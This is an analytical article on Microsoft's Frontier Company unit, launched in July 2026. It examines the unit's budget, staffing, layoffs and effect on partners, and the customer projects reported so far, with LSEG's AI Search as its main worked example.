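Judson Althoff announced the Frontier Company in a blog post on Thursday 2 July 2026, two days after Amazon announced its own unit. Some people at Microsoft suspected that Amazon had heard of the plan and hurried to be first, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's shareholders were also impatient. *Microsoft is deploying 6,000 engineers for customers to accelerate AI adoption* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company's shares had fallen more than 20% since January, their worst start to a year since 2000, while its capital spending had risen 63% in the latest quarter, to $38 billion.

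In the post, Microsoft promised to invest $2.5 billion and to place 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" with customers. Althoff wrote that the unit went beyond forward-deployed engineering by adding industry knowledge and change management (helping managers and staff get used to new ways of working). Palantir's engineers also trained staff and measured results, so the difference is smaller than he suggests. Foley quotes one of the unit's slogans, "No Pilots. Scale from Day One." Skipping the pilot may save a customer months, but it also removes a low-cost way to find out that a system doesn't work.

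A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire where most of the staff came from, but would not say whether the $2.5 billion was new money or part of existing budgets, or how long Microsoft would take to spend it. Microsoft also had not explained what would happen to its existing consulting groups.

### Legal status

A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the Frontier Company is "a purpose-built company" with its own leaders and "financial accountability", but would not describe it as legally separate from Microsoft. Some news outlets have wrongly called it a subsidiary.

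The difference matters most to investors. OpenAI could raise money for DeployCo from 19 partners because DeployCo is a company they can own part of. The only way to invest in the Frontier Company is to buy Microsoft shares, and Microsoft does not have to publish separate accounts for the unit. "Financial accountability" presumably means that the unit's president has a budget and targets, but Microsoft did not disclose them at the launch.

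### How far $2.5 billion goes

Divided among 6,000 people, $2.5 billion is about $417,000 each. Whether that is generous depends on how long the money has to last. Suppose that one person costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and travel, so that the whole staff costs $1.5 billion a year:

| Period | Spending per year | Per person per year | After paying the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $2.5 billion | $417,000 | $1 billion left over |
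| Two years | $1.25 billion | $208,000 | $250 million a year short |
| Three years | $833 million | $139,000 | $667 million a year short |

If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the $2.5 billion would cover staff for 20 months. If Microsoft spends the money in one year, it would have $1 billion left after paying staff for things like computing, extra hiring and discounted projects. If the money has to last three years, it would cover little more than half the cost of the staff, and customers' fees or other Microsoft budgets would have to pay for the rest.

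This calculation assumes that the $2.5 billion includes salaries. Most of these people already worked for Microsoft, so the company may be adding the whole sum to what it already spent on them, or it may be adding nothing and counting salaries it would have paid anyway. The announcement fits either case, so the $2.5 billion is a poor guide to how much more help customers will get.

The $2.5 billion is small next to Microsoft's spending on data centres and chips. In July Microsoft expected capital spending of about $175 billion for calendar 2026, and by October it had lowered that to about $170 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The unit's $2.5 billion is about 1.5% of the lower figure. Microsoft's capital spending between July and September was $45.2 billion, or about $2.5 billion every five days. But data centres serve every Azure customer for years, while most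 of the unit's money probably goes on people.

The $2.5 billion is better compared with the revenue of Microsoft's existing services. Consulting, support and related work brought in $8.26 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026). The $2.5 billion would equal 30% of that revenue if Microsoft spent it in one year, or about 10% a year over three years. Either would be a substantial commitment for a services business, provided the money is new.

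### Staff, leadership and industries

Microsoft had about 223,000 full-time employees at the end of June 2026, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). The Frontier Company's 6,000 people are about 2.7% of that workforce. The spokesperson said the unit would grow by moving people from elsewhere in Microsoft and by hiring engineers and AI and industry specialists from outside.

Microsoft did not say how many of the 6,000 are engineers. Foley describes them as "engineers and salespeople", while Althoff wrote of industry and engineering experts. Industry specialists can be useful on a project, but it also needs engineers to write the software. If half the staff were engineers, the unit would have 3,000, far more than the hundreds DeployCo had in July.

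Rodrigo Kede Lima, the unit's president, has spent his career selling technology to large organisations. He worked at IBM for more than 20 years and left in 2020 as general manager of its global integrated accounts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI*. At Microsoft he ran the Latin American business (Gordon, 2025, *Microsoft says Asia’s climb up the value chain*) and was president of the Americas enterprise business for about a year. He then became president of Microsoft Asia, which covers 20 countries and has 30,000 employees, according to Microsoft's *Rodrigo Kede Lima*.

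So Kede Lima has run a much larger organisation than this one, and he knows the kind of executive who has to approve a project. Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, co-founded the AI services firm at the centre of that venture. Kede Lima will depend more than Taylor on his deputies to judge whether a project is technically sound. A sales leader may also be quicker to see how a project will increase a customer's Azure bill than how it will increase the customer's profit, although Althoff has promised to work towards "measurable business outcomes".

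Microsoft did not publish a list of industries for the unit. The four customers Althoff named are the London Stock Exchange Group, the farmers' co-operative Land O'Lakes, the consumer-goods maker Unilever and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, so the unit does not seem to have limited itself to a few fields. It is hard to tell from four customers how many specialists the unit has in each field, and a bank considering a project would want to know how many of the 6,000 have worked in banking.

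### The job cuts of July 2026

On 6 July, four days after the launch, Microsoft announced that it was cutting about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs and resets Xbox*, reports that most of the cuts were in commercial sales and the Xbox games business. Xbox lost 1,600 people immediately and expected to lose another 1,600 during the fiscal year, according to AP's *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026).

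That leaves about 3,200 cuts outside Xbox. If all of those people had worked in sales and marketing, they would have been about 7% of its 43,000 employees. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, attributed these cuts to changes in what customers need, without giving details, and wrote that AI was not replacing the people who lost their jobs. Microsoft had also offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 employees in May, and more than 30% of them, or at least 2,600 people, accepted.

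GeekWire and Foley both reported on 2 July that the coming cuts would affect consulting jobs, but Microsoft did not say how many on 6 July. It is therefore unclear whether the older consulting groups shrank through transfers to the Frontier Company, layoffs, or both.

The timing suggests that Microsoft was moving money within its commercial business from selling products to deploying them. It had made a similar change in 2025, when it planned to replace laid-off salespeople with more technical ones. If each of the 3,200 people cost $250,000 a year, their departure would save $800 million a year before severance pay, or $2.4 billion over three years, close to the Frontier Company's $2.5 billion budget. The match may well be a coincidence, since Microsoft has not linked the two decisions and not all of the 3,200 worked in the commercial business. But savings of that size could have paid for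 nearly all of the unit without raising Microsoft's total spending.

The workforce may change again. On 27 October the Chinese news site Yicai reported in a headline that a voluntary departure plan covered nearly 30% of Microsoft's employees. The headline is listed under 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), an article on the company's quarterly results. If that share refers to the whole workforce, the plan covers about 65,000 people, compared with 8,750 in May. Including the Frontier Company's staff would be risky, because engineers with AI project experience are scarce and could easily join a competitor.

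### Whether it is a renamed consulting arm

Some evidence suggests that Microsoft has mainly renamed its consultants. Most of the unit's staff came from existing teams, as Foley's sources had expected. On 2 September, Microsoft also reorganised its financial reporting from three segments into two, called "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". In Agents and Infra, it renamed the line for consulting, support, training and its partner network from "Enterprise and partner services" to "Frontier and support services". Microsoft described the line as "otherwise unchanged", and revenue for each past quarter is identical under both names.

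Falls in consulting revenue also gave Microsoft a reason to sell its consultants' work under a more fashionable name. Microsoft reported that revenue from Industry Solutions, the former Microsoft Consulting Services, fell in fiscal 2023 and again in the quarter to September 2025. Services revenue as a whole grew by 4% and 5% in those periods because customers spent more on support. Customers weren't necessarily unhappy with the consultants, since Microsoft may have preferred to leave some of the work to partners.

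The same pattern continued in the Frontier Company's first quarter, from July to September 2026. Revenue from the renamed line rose 4%, and support accounted for the growth, according to AlphaSense. Three months is too short for 6,000 people to change an $8 billion business. If Microsoft undercharges for its engineers' work to win more computing business, much of the benefit will be reported under Azure.

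The new name in the accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show who is working with a customer, or how. Microsoft would probably report the engineers' fees as services revenue even if their work were completely new.

There are better reasons to think the Frontier Company is more than a name. Before July, at least four parts of Microsoft had forward-deployed engineers or people doing similar work, and a large customer could have dealt with several of them. Bringing such teams under one president should make it easier to decide which customers get engineers, and to reuse what a team has built for one customer at another. Microsoft has also promised to hire from outside, and its annual report lists helping customers with Frontier Transformation among the areas where it is investing significant resources.

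A change in how Microsoft judges the work would matter even more. In the trial, it used speed and the customer's rating, not money earned or saved, to assess at least one of the architects who set up projects. If Kede Lima's teams have to show that a customer's costs fell or its income rose, they will have good reason to turn down projects that are easy to build but worth little. Althoff's talk of measurable outcomes suggests such a change, but he did not say who would measure them or what would happen to a team that missed its target.

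Althoff announced no equivalent of Palantir's product engineers, who turned what its field engineers built into general tools. The Frontier Company's staff can pass requests to the teams that make Foundry or Copilot, but those teams have many other demands on their time. Without its own product engineers, the unit could end up building a separate system for each customer, as consulting firms do.

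The Frontier Company looks like a reorganisation of services Microsoft already offered, with a single leader and an unknown amount of extra money. GeekWire similarly calls it "less a new company than a new push" behind existing work. This is not necessarily bad for customers, because finding 6,000 new engineers could have taken years, while people from the old groups know Microsoft's products and could start at once. It is more useful for customers to ask who will be on their team and what those people have built before than whether the unit is new.

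### Large consulting firms and smaller partners

Microsoft has more than 500,000 partners, according to CRN. They range from global systems integrators to small firms that resell licences and look after a few local companies' computers. Microsoft says in its annual report that this network helps sell, deploy and manage its products. The Frontier Company can help some partners and take work from others.

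At the launch, Althoff named only large firms as allies: Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC. Accenture and EY already had agreements with Microsoft to send engineers to clients together. These firms can supply far more people than the Frontier Company has, and they already know many of the executives it wants to reach. They are also important customers. Microsoft told investors in July that KPMG, for example, is extending Copilot to a workforce of more than 276,000, which gives Microsoft a strong reason not to upset the firm.

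Even so, these firms have to share the most profitable work with a competitor. Microsoft was already a rival before the Frontier Company existed, and its annual report lists "multinational consulting firms" among the competitors of its services business. But Microsoft now wants its own engineers to help choose what a customer builds, the part of a project where consultants charge the most and have the most influence over what comes next.

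Smaller partners have more to lose. Foley expects the launch to hurt partners outside the group of large integrators because Microsoft could bypass them and deal with their customers directly. For example, a local firm might have run a manufacturer's Microsoft software for ten years and hope to build the manufacturer's first agents. If Microsoft's engineers build them instead, they will learn where the manufacturer keeps its data and which managers make the decisions, and the manufacturer will probably ask them to build the next agent too. The local firm may keep the maintenance work, but it will have lost the growing business of building agents.

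Price could make this worse. Microsoft can afford to send engineers cheaply or for free if the customer then spends more on Azure and Copilot. A small consulting firm has to earn a profit on its people's time, and no partner that depends on fees could match Microsoft's prices for long.

But 6,000 people cannot take over the work of 500,000 partners. If every one of them worked in a team of five and each team completed four projects a year, the most they could do would be:

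- Teams: 6,000 ÷ 5 = 1,200.
- Projects: 1,200 × 4 = 4,800 a year.
- Customers, at two projects each as in the trial: 4,800 ÷ 2 = 2,400 a year.

Microsoft had more than 120,000 Foundry customers by October, according to AlphaSense, so the unit could reach about 2% of them in a year. The actual share will be lower because some of the staff manage, sell or advise. Most small partners are unlikely to find the Frontier Company working for one of their customers any time soon. The risk is greatest for partners that specialise in AI and depend on one or two very large clients.

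Microsoft says it needs its partners. In an interview for CRN's May cover story, Althoff called them a competitive advantage and said Microsoft could succeed in bringing AI to customers only through them. In the July announcement, he promised to work closely with them "across all markets and segments globally". He gave the CRN interview before the launch, so he was not responding to the complaint that the new unit will take partners' work. The announcement did not offer smaller firms anything definite, such as a share of the projects, payment for introducing a customer or the right to take over when the engineers leave.

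Competitors were more specific than Microsoft about how partners could take part. Amazon's plan at launch included projects led by partners, who keep the reusable parts of what they build. A vice president at OpenAI told CRN in June that its top-tier partners could join its forward-deployed engineering programme for complex projects, and Salesforce has a similar network for selected firms. These programmes favour partners with advanced technical skills, so they don't help a ten-person reseller much. But a specialist AI firm deciding which supplier to build its business around could find Amazon's terms more attractive than a general promise from Microsoft.

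Smaller firms have the advantage of knowing their customers well. Peter Doyle runs Treeline, a Microsoft partner in San Francisco that started in 2025 and uses AI to make its technicians more productive. He told CRN that software may improve the service to a degree, but that the human relationship with a customer is "never going away". That is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace firms like his, but it is less reassuring when the competitor is a Microsoft engineer who spends several months in the customer's office and builds a relationship too.

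Mid-sized companies are the obvious place for smaller partners to look for work, since the Frontier Company has too few people to serve many of them. The partners will face competition there too from Ode, which Anthropic and its investors set up to serve companies of that size.

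## How a project runs, from choosing a goal to operating the system

Microsoft divides a Frontier Company project into four stages: identify, build, scale, and operate and optimise. Microsoft names them on the unit's web page but does not explain who does what in each. Microsoft's *From AI Adoption to Frontier Transformation* (2026) describes a similar sequence at PwC, from finding valuable uses of AI to building the system, rolling it out and running it. The division of work in this table is illustrative and based on how such projects usually run.

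| Stage | Who does what | What it produces | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The customer's managers choose a goal; industry specialists study how staff do the work now | A target, a measured starting point and a list of the data needed | The team picks a task that is easy to automate but worth little |
| Build | Microsoft's engineers and the customer's developers connect data and write the agent; ordinary users try it | A working system and a set of test questions | The data is missing or wrong, or a department withholds it |
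| Scale | Managers change jobs and procedures; engineers add users and computing capacity | A system in everyday use | Staff ignore the system, or it costs more than it saves |
| Operate and optimise | The customer's IT staff and Microsoft's engineers watch the system and correct it | Regular updates, with reports on quality and cost | Answers get worse after a change and nobody notices |

Workspace AI Search, from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), is a useful example because LSEG has published a detailed guide to it. LSEG runs the stock exchange and sells financial data. Bankers, traders and analysts use its Workspace program to look up prices, company accounts and news, and AI Search lets them do so by asking questions in plain English. Abhay Pradhan, LSEG's head of AI engineering, says LSEG built AI Search with Microsoft's forward-deployed engineers.

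LSEG's *AI Search Release Notes* (2026) date the general release of AI Search to 23 June, nine days before Microsoft launched the Frontier Company, so Microsoft and LSEG did most of the work before the unit existed. Microsoft still presented AI Search as an early result at the launch.

### Choosing a goal and measuring the starting point

Microsoft advises business leaders to check that their organisation is ready, identify where AI could be valuable and map the existing workflow before drawing up a plan. LSEG's *Act with the same confidence at a new speed* describes how, before AI Search, finance professionals had to search several tools, read through documents and combine the results themselves to answer a complex question.

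That identifies a problem but sets no target. A bank that wants to know whether AI Search is worth paying for would have to record these things before its analysts start using it:

- how many minutes a typical question takes, including checking the answer;
- how many such questions the analysts handle in a month;
- how often their answers contain mistakes;
- what the bank spends on this work, including overtime and outside researchers;
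- the same figures for similar analysts who will not get AI Search yet.

The last item matters because work can speed up for other reasons, such as a quiet month. The bank can allow for that with a simple subtraction:

time saved by the system = fall in time among users − fall in time among non-users

Suppose users of AI Search go from 40 minutes per question to 22, while colleagues without it go from 40 to 34. The system has saved 12 minutes per question. Without the comparison group, the bank would put the saving at 18 minutes, which is half again too high.

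The bank should set a target in money as well as in minutes. A company that brings in Microsoft's engineers should count its own staff's time and the engineers' normal price as costs, even if Microsoft sends them for free. Otherwise the first project will look like a better investment than the next one turns out to be.

### Connecting data and building the agent

Companies keep both structured and unstructured data. LSEG describes structured data as easily searched data in a predefined format, such as a spreadsheet or database. Unstructured data includes emails, PDFs and transcripts. Finding out why a company's profit fell may require both, with the figure in a database and the explanation in a transcript.

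Fabric, Microsoft's set of data tools, brings structured data from separate systems into one place. An agent also has to know what the data means. The sales department may count a whole company as one customer while the support department counts each person who calls, so an agent that combines their records could badly miscount customers.

Microsoft's "IQ" layer is meant to prevent such mistakes. Microsoft describes it as a shared understanding of the business for agents and Copilot. Fabric IQ holds definitions of things such as customers and orders and how they relate. Work IQ draws on emails, files and meetings, and Foundry IQ finds relevant documents for agents. A manager still has to decide if two departments disagree about what a customer is.

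Developers build the agent in Microsoft Foundry. They choose a model, write its instructions, list the tools it may use and test it. They can use more than one model, such as a cheap one to sort incoming questions and a stronger one to write the answers. AI Search uses OpenAI's GPT-5 or later and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or later, both on Azure.

Preparing the data can take much longer than building the agent. In an April trading statement, LSEG (2026) said that three years of work with Microsoft on its data had sped up its new products. It had 33 petabytes (33 million gigabytes) of data to deal with. Most companies have far less, but one that has not put its data in order should not expect its engineers to move as fast as LSEG's did in 2026.

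### One analyst's question

AI Search relies on two techniques, one of which is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the system finds relevant material and gives it to a language model, which uses it to write the answer. Without that step, the model would depend on what it learned in training, which may be out of date and does not include a company's private data.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and software. An MCP server is a program that lists, in a standard format, the data and functions it offers. An agent can read the list and send a request, so developers don't have to write a different kind of connection for every source. LSEG (2025) announced in October 2025 that agents built with Microsoft's tools would get its licensed data this way. LSEG's server can also supply customers' own AI systems and other companies' software,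 according to Structured Retail Products' *Microsoft and LSEG partner to scale agentic AI models for global finance*.

Suppose an analyst asks which semiconductor companies have the highest forecast growth in earnings per share for 2026, and what their managers said about demand for AI chips on recent earnings calls. LSEG (2026) includes almost the same question among the samples in its guide for users. AI Search could handle it like this:

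1. It checks which data the analyst's licence covers and ignores the rest.
2. A language model splits the question into a request for numbers and a search of documents.
3. The system sends the request for numbers to an MCP server, which returns the forecasts. Three companies come out on top.
4. The system searches those companies' transcripts for passages about demand for AI chips. It looks for similar meaning as well as matching words, so it can find a passage about "orders for accelerators".
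5. The model writes a short answer from the forecasts and passages, with a citation beside each figure and statement.
6. The analyst clicks on a citation, and the transcript opens with the exact passage highlighted.

LSEG documents the licence check, the models and the citations. Pradhan says AI Search combines RAG and MCP, but the order of the steps and the use of MCP for the forecasts are illustrative. Using MCP for the forecasts but not the transcripts is plausible because LSEG's customers could already get forecasts from its MCP server by July, while transcripts were still to come.

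LSEG treats research by banks and brokers differently. AI Search finds candidate passages in their reports, then a model picks the ones that best answer the question. AI Search shows these passages word for word, separately from the rest of the answer, and does not summarise them. Only users who subscribe to the research can see them.

Citations make an answer easier to check, but they don't guarantee it is right. If the system misses a company in step 3, every citation can be accurate and the ranking will still be wrong. In a December 2025 note on an earlier test version, LSEG warned that the system could invent an answer and attach references that did not support it. According to the June release notes for AI Search, citations are sometimes incomplete or missing, and very complex questions can produce incomplete answers. The analyst's question has several parts, so its answer especially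 needs checking.

### "No pilots. Scale from day one."

Microsoft argues against pilots, saying that many organisations try AI on a small scale without changing how people work, so the effect stays small and does not last. A pilot can also succeed without testing the parts of the project most likely to fail, if it uses a tidy sample of data and a few enthusiastic employees.

Jens Hilmer, an executive at the insurer HDI Global, gives some support to this view in Technology Record's *Microsoft launches Cloud and AI Frontier Week*. He says that building shared technical foundations and rules early let the company move from isolated pilots to using AI in underwriting, claims and customer service. However, HDI Global did run pilots first.

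LSEG, Microsoft's leading example, also ran a pilot, despite the slogan's advice to customers to skip that step. In April 2026 it told investors that AI Search was "in pilot", with a wider launch planned in the following months. Between the pilot and the general release, it improved the charts, made sources easier to review and let users give more precise feedback. LSEG also used external pilots for its first generative AI feature in Workspace.

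A pilot is worth running if:

chance of failure × money saved by stopping early > cost of the pilot + cost of the delay

Suppose a pilot costs $300,000, the full system costs $3 million, and the delay from running the pilot first costs the company another $300,000 in lost benefits. If the pilot reliably exposes a bad project, it pays for itself when the chance of failure is above 20%. Few companies could be confident that a new agent had a better than 80% chance of success. The pilot is worth less if it is so easy that a bad project passes.

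A gradual rollout also provides the comparison group that the bank needed to measure its time savings, because employees who already have the system can be compared with those who don't yet.

The slogan makes more sense if it means that engineers should build the first version with real data and proper security, so that the customer can expand it without starting again. The slogan also suits customers who have already finished their trials. *Microsoft Shifts Its Enterprise AI Strategy from Building Models to Deployment* (Waters, 2026) describes the unit's purpose as moving projects from pilots into production, which assumes the pilots already exist.

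### Controlling agents and tracking their cost

Once staff depend on an agent, someone has to know what it can do and who is responsible for it. Agent 365 lists each agent in a central register and gives it its own identity and permissions. The customer's IT staff can see which data an agent uses, limit its access, or block it. For example, they can let an agent read invoices but not approve payments. They can also find agents whose creators have left the company.

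Controls like these work only as well as the permissions behind them. LSEG lists "occasional inconsistencies in access handling" among AI Search's known issues and says they may affect which data users get. An analyst who doesn't know the system has left out data could mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

FinOps, short for financial operations, is the practice of tracking what cloud computing and AI cost and assigning each cost to the team or product responsible for it. Microsoft recommends it as the way to assess ROI. One useful measure is:

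cost per useful answer = total cost ÷ number of answers that staff could use

If a system costs $30,000 a month and answers 100,000 questions, each answer costs 30 cents. If staff can use only three-quarters of the answers, each useful answer costs 40 cents. A manager can use this second figure to check whether a cheaper model saves money or just produces more answers that nobody can use.

AI Search shows why the cost needs watching. LSEG gives each user a monthly allowance and measures usage by the complexity of questions rather than their number, so questions that draw on several sources, compare companies or involve calculations use up more of it. LSEG advises users to ask narrower questions and to start a new chat when they change topic, so that the system does not carry over the old conversation.

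FinOps covers the cost side of ROI well but covers little of the benefit, since a computing bill does not show whether an analyst made a better decision or the bank needed less overtime. The customer needs the measurements from before the project to assess the benefit.

### How the learning loop works

Microsoft promises a "continuous loop of improvement", which it also calls a learning loop. The system does not get better simply because people use it. LSEG says it will not use customers' questions and answers to train the underlying model, so improvements have to come from people changing the system around it. One round of the loop could go like this:

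1. **Log:** the system records each question, the material it found, its answer, the cost and any feedback.
2. **Grade:** specialists check a random sample of answers. A second model can grade many more, provided that people check its grades too.
3. **Correct:** if the search missed the right document, engineers change the retrieval. If the model had the document but misread it, they rewrite the prompt (the model's standing instructions) or try another model.
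4. **Test:** engineers rerun a fixed set of questions, including ones that the old version answered correctly.
5. **Release:** they give the new version to a small group of users first and then to everyone.

Suppose specialists grade 200 answers and find 170 correct, or 85%. Most of the mistakes come from searches that missed a relevant document, so the engineers change how the system searches. When they rerun the questions, the change fixes 12 wrong answers but breaks 3 right ones, raising the score to 179, or 89.5%. If the change made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

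The engineers would still need to look at the three new mistakes, because one wrong figure in a report to a client could matter more than several minor improvements. They would also need fresh questions now and then, because a team that keeps adjusting a system to the same 200 questions can raise its score without making it better at answering new ones.

Speaker Deck's *Becoming a Frontier Firm* summarises a 44-page playbook in which Microsoft tells companies to put what makes them distinctive into "evals and a learning system". Evals are tests like the 200 questions. They are valuable because the customer's experts have to write down what a good answer looks like, which a model supplier usually can't do for them.

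LSEG has documented parts of its own feedback loop. Users can rate an answer thumbs up or down, choose reasons for a bad rating and add comments. LSEG also interviews users and may analyse their anonymised chats to evaluate the product. Ratings alone would miss many mistakes because users can't report errors they don't notice. LSEG's guide does not give an accuracy rate for AI Search, so outsiders can't tell how much the loop has improved it.

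### What LSEG has reported so far

The published results are mostly about use. LSEG's *Interim results for six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026), published on 30 July, reports 17,000 active users for AI Search, though LSEG did not define "active". LSEG says Workspace has more than 350,000 users, so about 5% of them were active in AI Search. That is a reasonable start for a product that had been generally available for a few weeks, especially as some Workspace users, such as those in mainland China, cannot use it.

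By October, 95% of LSEG's 200 largest customers were using its AI products, according to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026). The figure covers all of LSEG's AI products, and a bank with thousands of employees could presumably count as a user even if only one team used them.

LSEG's *Workspace AI capabilities* promises to "turn hours of research into minutes" but gives no measurement to support it. LSEG has not reported revenue or profit from AI Search separately. Morningstar headlined a July note "Management Remains Coy on AI Demand Impact". On the half-year earnings call, LSEG said the new AI tools had increased engagement with Workspace. Revenue in Workflows, the business that includes Workspace, grew 2.8%, compared with 7.5% in data and feeds. The half-year ended a week after the general release, so these figures don't show that AI Search has failed.

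Future revenue may not settle the question either. LSEG plans to reflect the value of AI Search in its annual price review and charge extra for heavy use. WatersTechnology's *LSEG caps free prompts as it moves to increase AI revenues* reports that subscriptions already include AI Search up to a limit. If LSEG raises the subscription price, customers who never use AI Search will pay for it too. Revenue from the extra charges would be better evidence of its value, because customers can avoid those charges by asking fewer questions.

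## What customers have built and what has been measured

Microsoft has named eight organisations that have worked with its embedded engineers. It listed LSEG, Novo Nordisk, Land O'Lakes and Unilever in the launch announcement, and BMW, McKesson, Northern Trust and Siemens on the unit's web page. *The High-Touch Pivot* (Ellison, 2026) also names 3M, but the article appears to be AI-written, so 3M's involvement is less certain.

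LSEG has published far more about its project than the other customers have. The table covers the other customers. A result is "measured" if someone recorded it, "estimated" if someone judged it, and "hoped for" if it is a forecast. None of the results in the table is clearly a measurement.

| Customer | System | Stage | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Agent that analyses clinical trial data | In use | More than 50 ideas evaluated per quarter, up from 5 to 10 | Estimated |
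| Novo Nordisk | Same agent | In use | Analyses in minutes, not weeks | Hoped for |
| McKesson | Agent that drafts appeals against refused insurance claims | Built; extent of use unknown | Work cut from hours to minutes | Hoped for |
| Northern Trust | Undisclosed product or service for clients | Apparently in use | Faster revenue, a happier client | Executive's opinion, no figure |
| Siemens | Improvements to an assistant for product designers | Part of a Siemens product | Quicker, better-informed decisions | Claim without a figure |
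| Land O'Lakes | Digital assistant for agriculture | Built | "Measurable outcomes" | No figure |
| Unilever | Undisclosed | Unknown | "Measurable outcomes" | No figure |
| BMW | Undisclosed | Unknown | None | – |
| 3M | Agents for credit checks and overdue accounts | Under way in July 2026 | None | – |

### Novo Nordisk's choice of drug projects

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has put data from its completed clinical trials into one system, FounData. The system holds more than 200,000 patient-years of data (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year) in a common format, according to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk*. To find out whether a drug works better in people with kidney disease, for example, a researcher used to need help from doctors, data scientists and biostatisticians. Teams could spend months on such a question and often found too little evidence to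 continue.

The researcher types the question in ordinary language into the agent that Microsoft's engineers helped build. The agent finds the relevant trial data, writes code to analyse it and returns the result with an explanation. A biostatistician or another expert checks the work before it influences a major decision. The two companies ran thousands of automated tests before putting the agent into use.

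Sid Prabhu, who leads the team behind FounData's AI applications, says Novo Nordisk might once have had the capacity to "pursue" five to ten strong ideas in a quarter and can now "evaluate" more than 50. The two numbers may not be comparable, because pursuing an idea may take much more work than evaluating one. Both describe the team's capacity, not the number of ideas it actually worked on.

The claim about speed is even less certain. Healthcare Digital reports that the agent has already cut the time from weeks to minutes, but in Althoff's review of the year to June 2026, Microsoft says only that Novo Nordisk "expects" this.

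Testing more ideas also produces more false leads. Suppose that none of the ideas is any good and that each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck:

- 8 ideas a quarter × 5% = 0.4 false leads.
- 50 ideas a quarter × 5% = 2.5 false leads.

Biostatisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they run more tests. Prabhu says the agent can also identify confounding factors, which are other differences between patients that might explain a result. Still, a false lead that they miss could lead the company to run an expensive trial. Mishal Patel, who heads AI and digital innovation at Novo Nordisk, says the agent raises the probability of success at the start of drug development. Novo Nordisk could test this by checking whether ideas chosen with the agent hold up in later trials more often than earlier ideas did, but that will take years.

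At Novo Nordisk, as at LSEG, Microsoft's engineers started with well-organised data. A Novo Nordisk executive told MedCity News that FounData had 20 billion data points, that it would take in data from about 1,500 randomised trials, and that the company had built it itself on Azure. Novo Nordisk also has a team that looks for partnerships with large technology firms and matches them to internal needs, according to its *Building alliances with big tech*.

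### Appeals at McKesson and a client project at Northern Trust

McKesson is an American distributor of medicines. Its subsidiary Biologics supplies specialist drugs, and its nurses and pharmacists help patients with rare diseases get treatment and appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, according to Biologics by McKesson's *Expedite rare disease access and appeals through tailored care*. An appeal usually has to explain from the patient's records why the drug is necessary. Microsoft's engineers worked with Biologics to build an agent in Copilot Studio that helps with this.

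Mudasser Zaheer, a chief information officer at McKesson, says its nurses expect the agent to cut claims-related work "from hours to minutes". Their forecast is some evidence because they know the work well, but they may be thinking only of the time needed to draft an appeal, not to check it.

Speed also matters less than whether the appeals succeed. Suppose insurers refuse 100 claims a month, and nurses appeal them all and win 60. If the agent's letters are quicker to write but weaker, and only 50 appeals succeed, ten more patients go without their drug. But if the nurses had time to appeal only 50 refusals and won 30, then 20 more patients would get their drug with the agent's weaker letters. To judge the agent, McKesson would need to know how many appeals it files, how many it wins and how long patients wait.

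Preventing a refusal would save more time than speeding up the appeal. McKesson offers medical practices a separate AI tool, Glide Health, that checks claims before submission and flags those an insurer is likely to refuse.

Northern Trust manages and looks after investments for institutions and wealthy families. On the Frontier Company's page, Northern Trust's chief operating officer, Pete Cherecwich, says Microsoft's engineers got a product to market that the bank might otherwise have given a lower priority. He also says revenue now arrives much faster and the client is happier, but he does not describe the product or give a figure.

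His comment supports the argument that embedded engineers let a company do work its own staff have no time for. It is weaker evidence of a good return, since a bank presumably gives low priority to projects it expects to be worth less. The extra revenue could still justify the expense if Microsoft charged little for the engineers.

Northern Trust has wider plans for AI. Its chief executive, Michael O'Grady, says in WatersTechnology's *Northern Trust details its AI strategy* that the bank is using AI to spread knowledge and expertise as well as to make small gains in efficiency. Cherecwich had also discussed the bank's collaboration with Microsoft on the podcast Faster Forward, alongside the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna. Cherecwich knows the relationship well but is not a neutral source.

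### Manufacturing, food and farming

Siemens sells Teamcenter, software that manufacturers use to manage a product from design to maintenance. Microsoft's engineers helped improve the software's AI assistant, Teamcenter Copilot. Most of the users who benefit work for Siemens's customers in manufacturing, health care and energy. Joe Bohman, a Siemens executive, says these users can make faster and better-informed decisions. Siemens could check this by comparing how long design changes take at companies with and without the assistant. The assistant could also earn Siemens a return by helping it sell more Teamcenter subscriptions, even if users' decisions don't improve.

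BMW's Marco Görgmaier says only that teams from BMW and Microsoft explored new ways of solving complex problems. He praises their shared wish to turn AI into business value but doesn't claim that they have done so.

According to Ellison, Microsoft's engineers are building agents for 3M's shared business services department. The agents help check customers' credit and assess overdue accounts, using models from several suppliers. Staff can follow the agents' work on a dashboard and approve their decisions. The project would be unusually easy to measure, because 3M could compare the agents' credit decisions with the share of customers who later failed to pay.

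In January 2026 Microsoft wrote that Land O'Lakes, the farmers' cooperative, was developing a digital assistant for American agriculture. Technology Record's *How Microsoft is helping businesses turn AI and data into real-world impact* describes the assistant as already built, though Microsoft supports the magazine. If Althoff meant this project when he claimed "measurable outcomes" in July, those outcomes are more likely to be time saved or questions answered than better harvests, since farmers would have had little time to use the assistant in the field.

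Althoff made the same claim about Unilever without describing the project. Estrada and Herrera repeated the claim in Fortune and attributed it to him, so their article adds no independent evidence.

### Retail, energy and banking cases without embedded engineers

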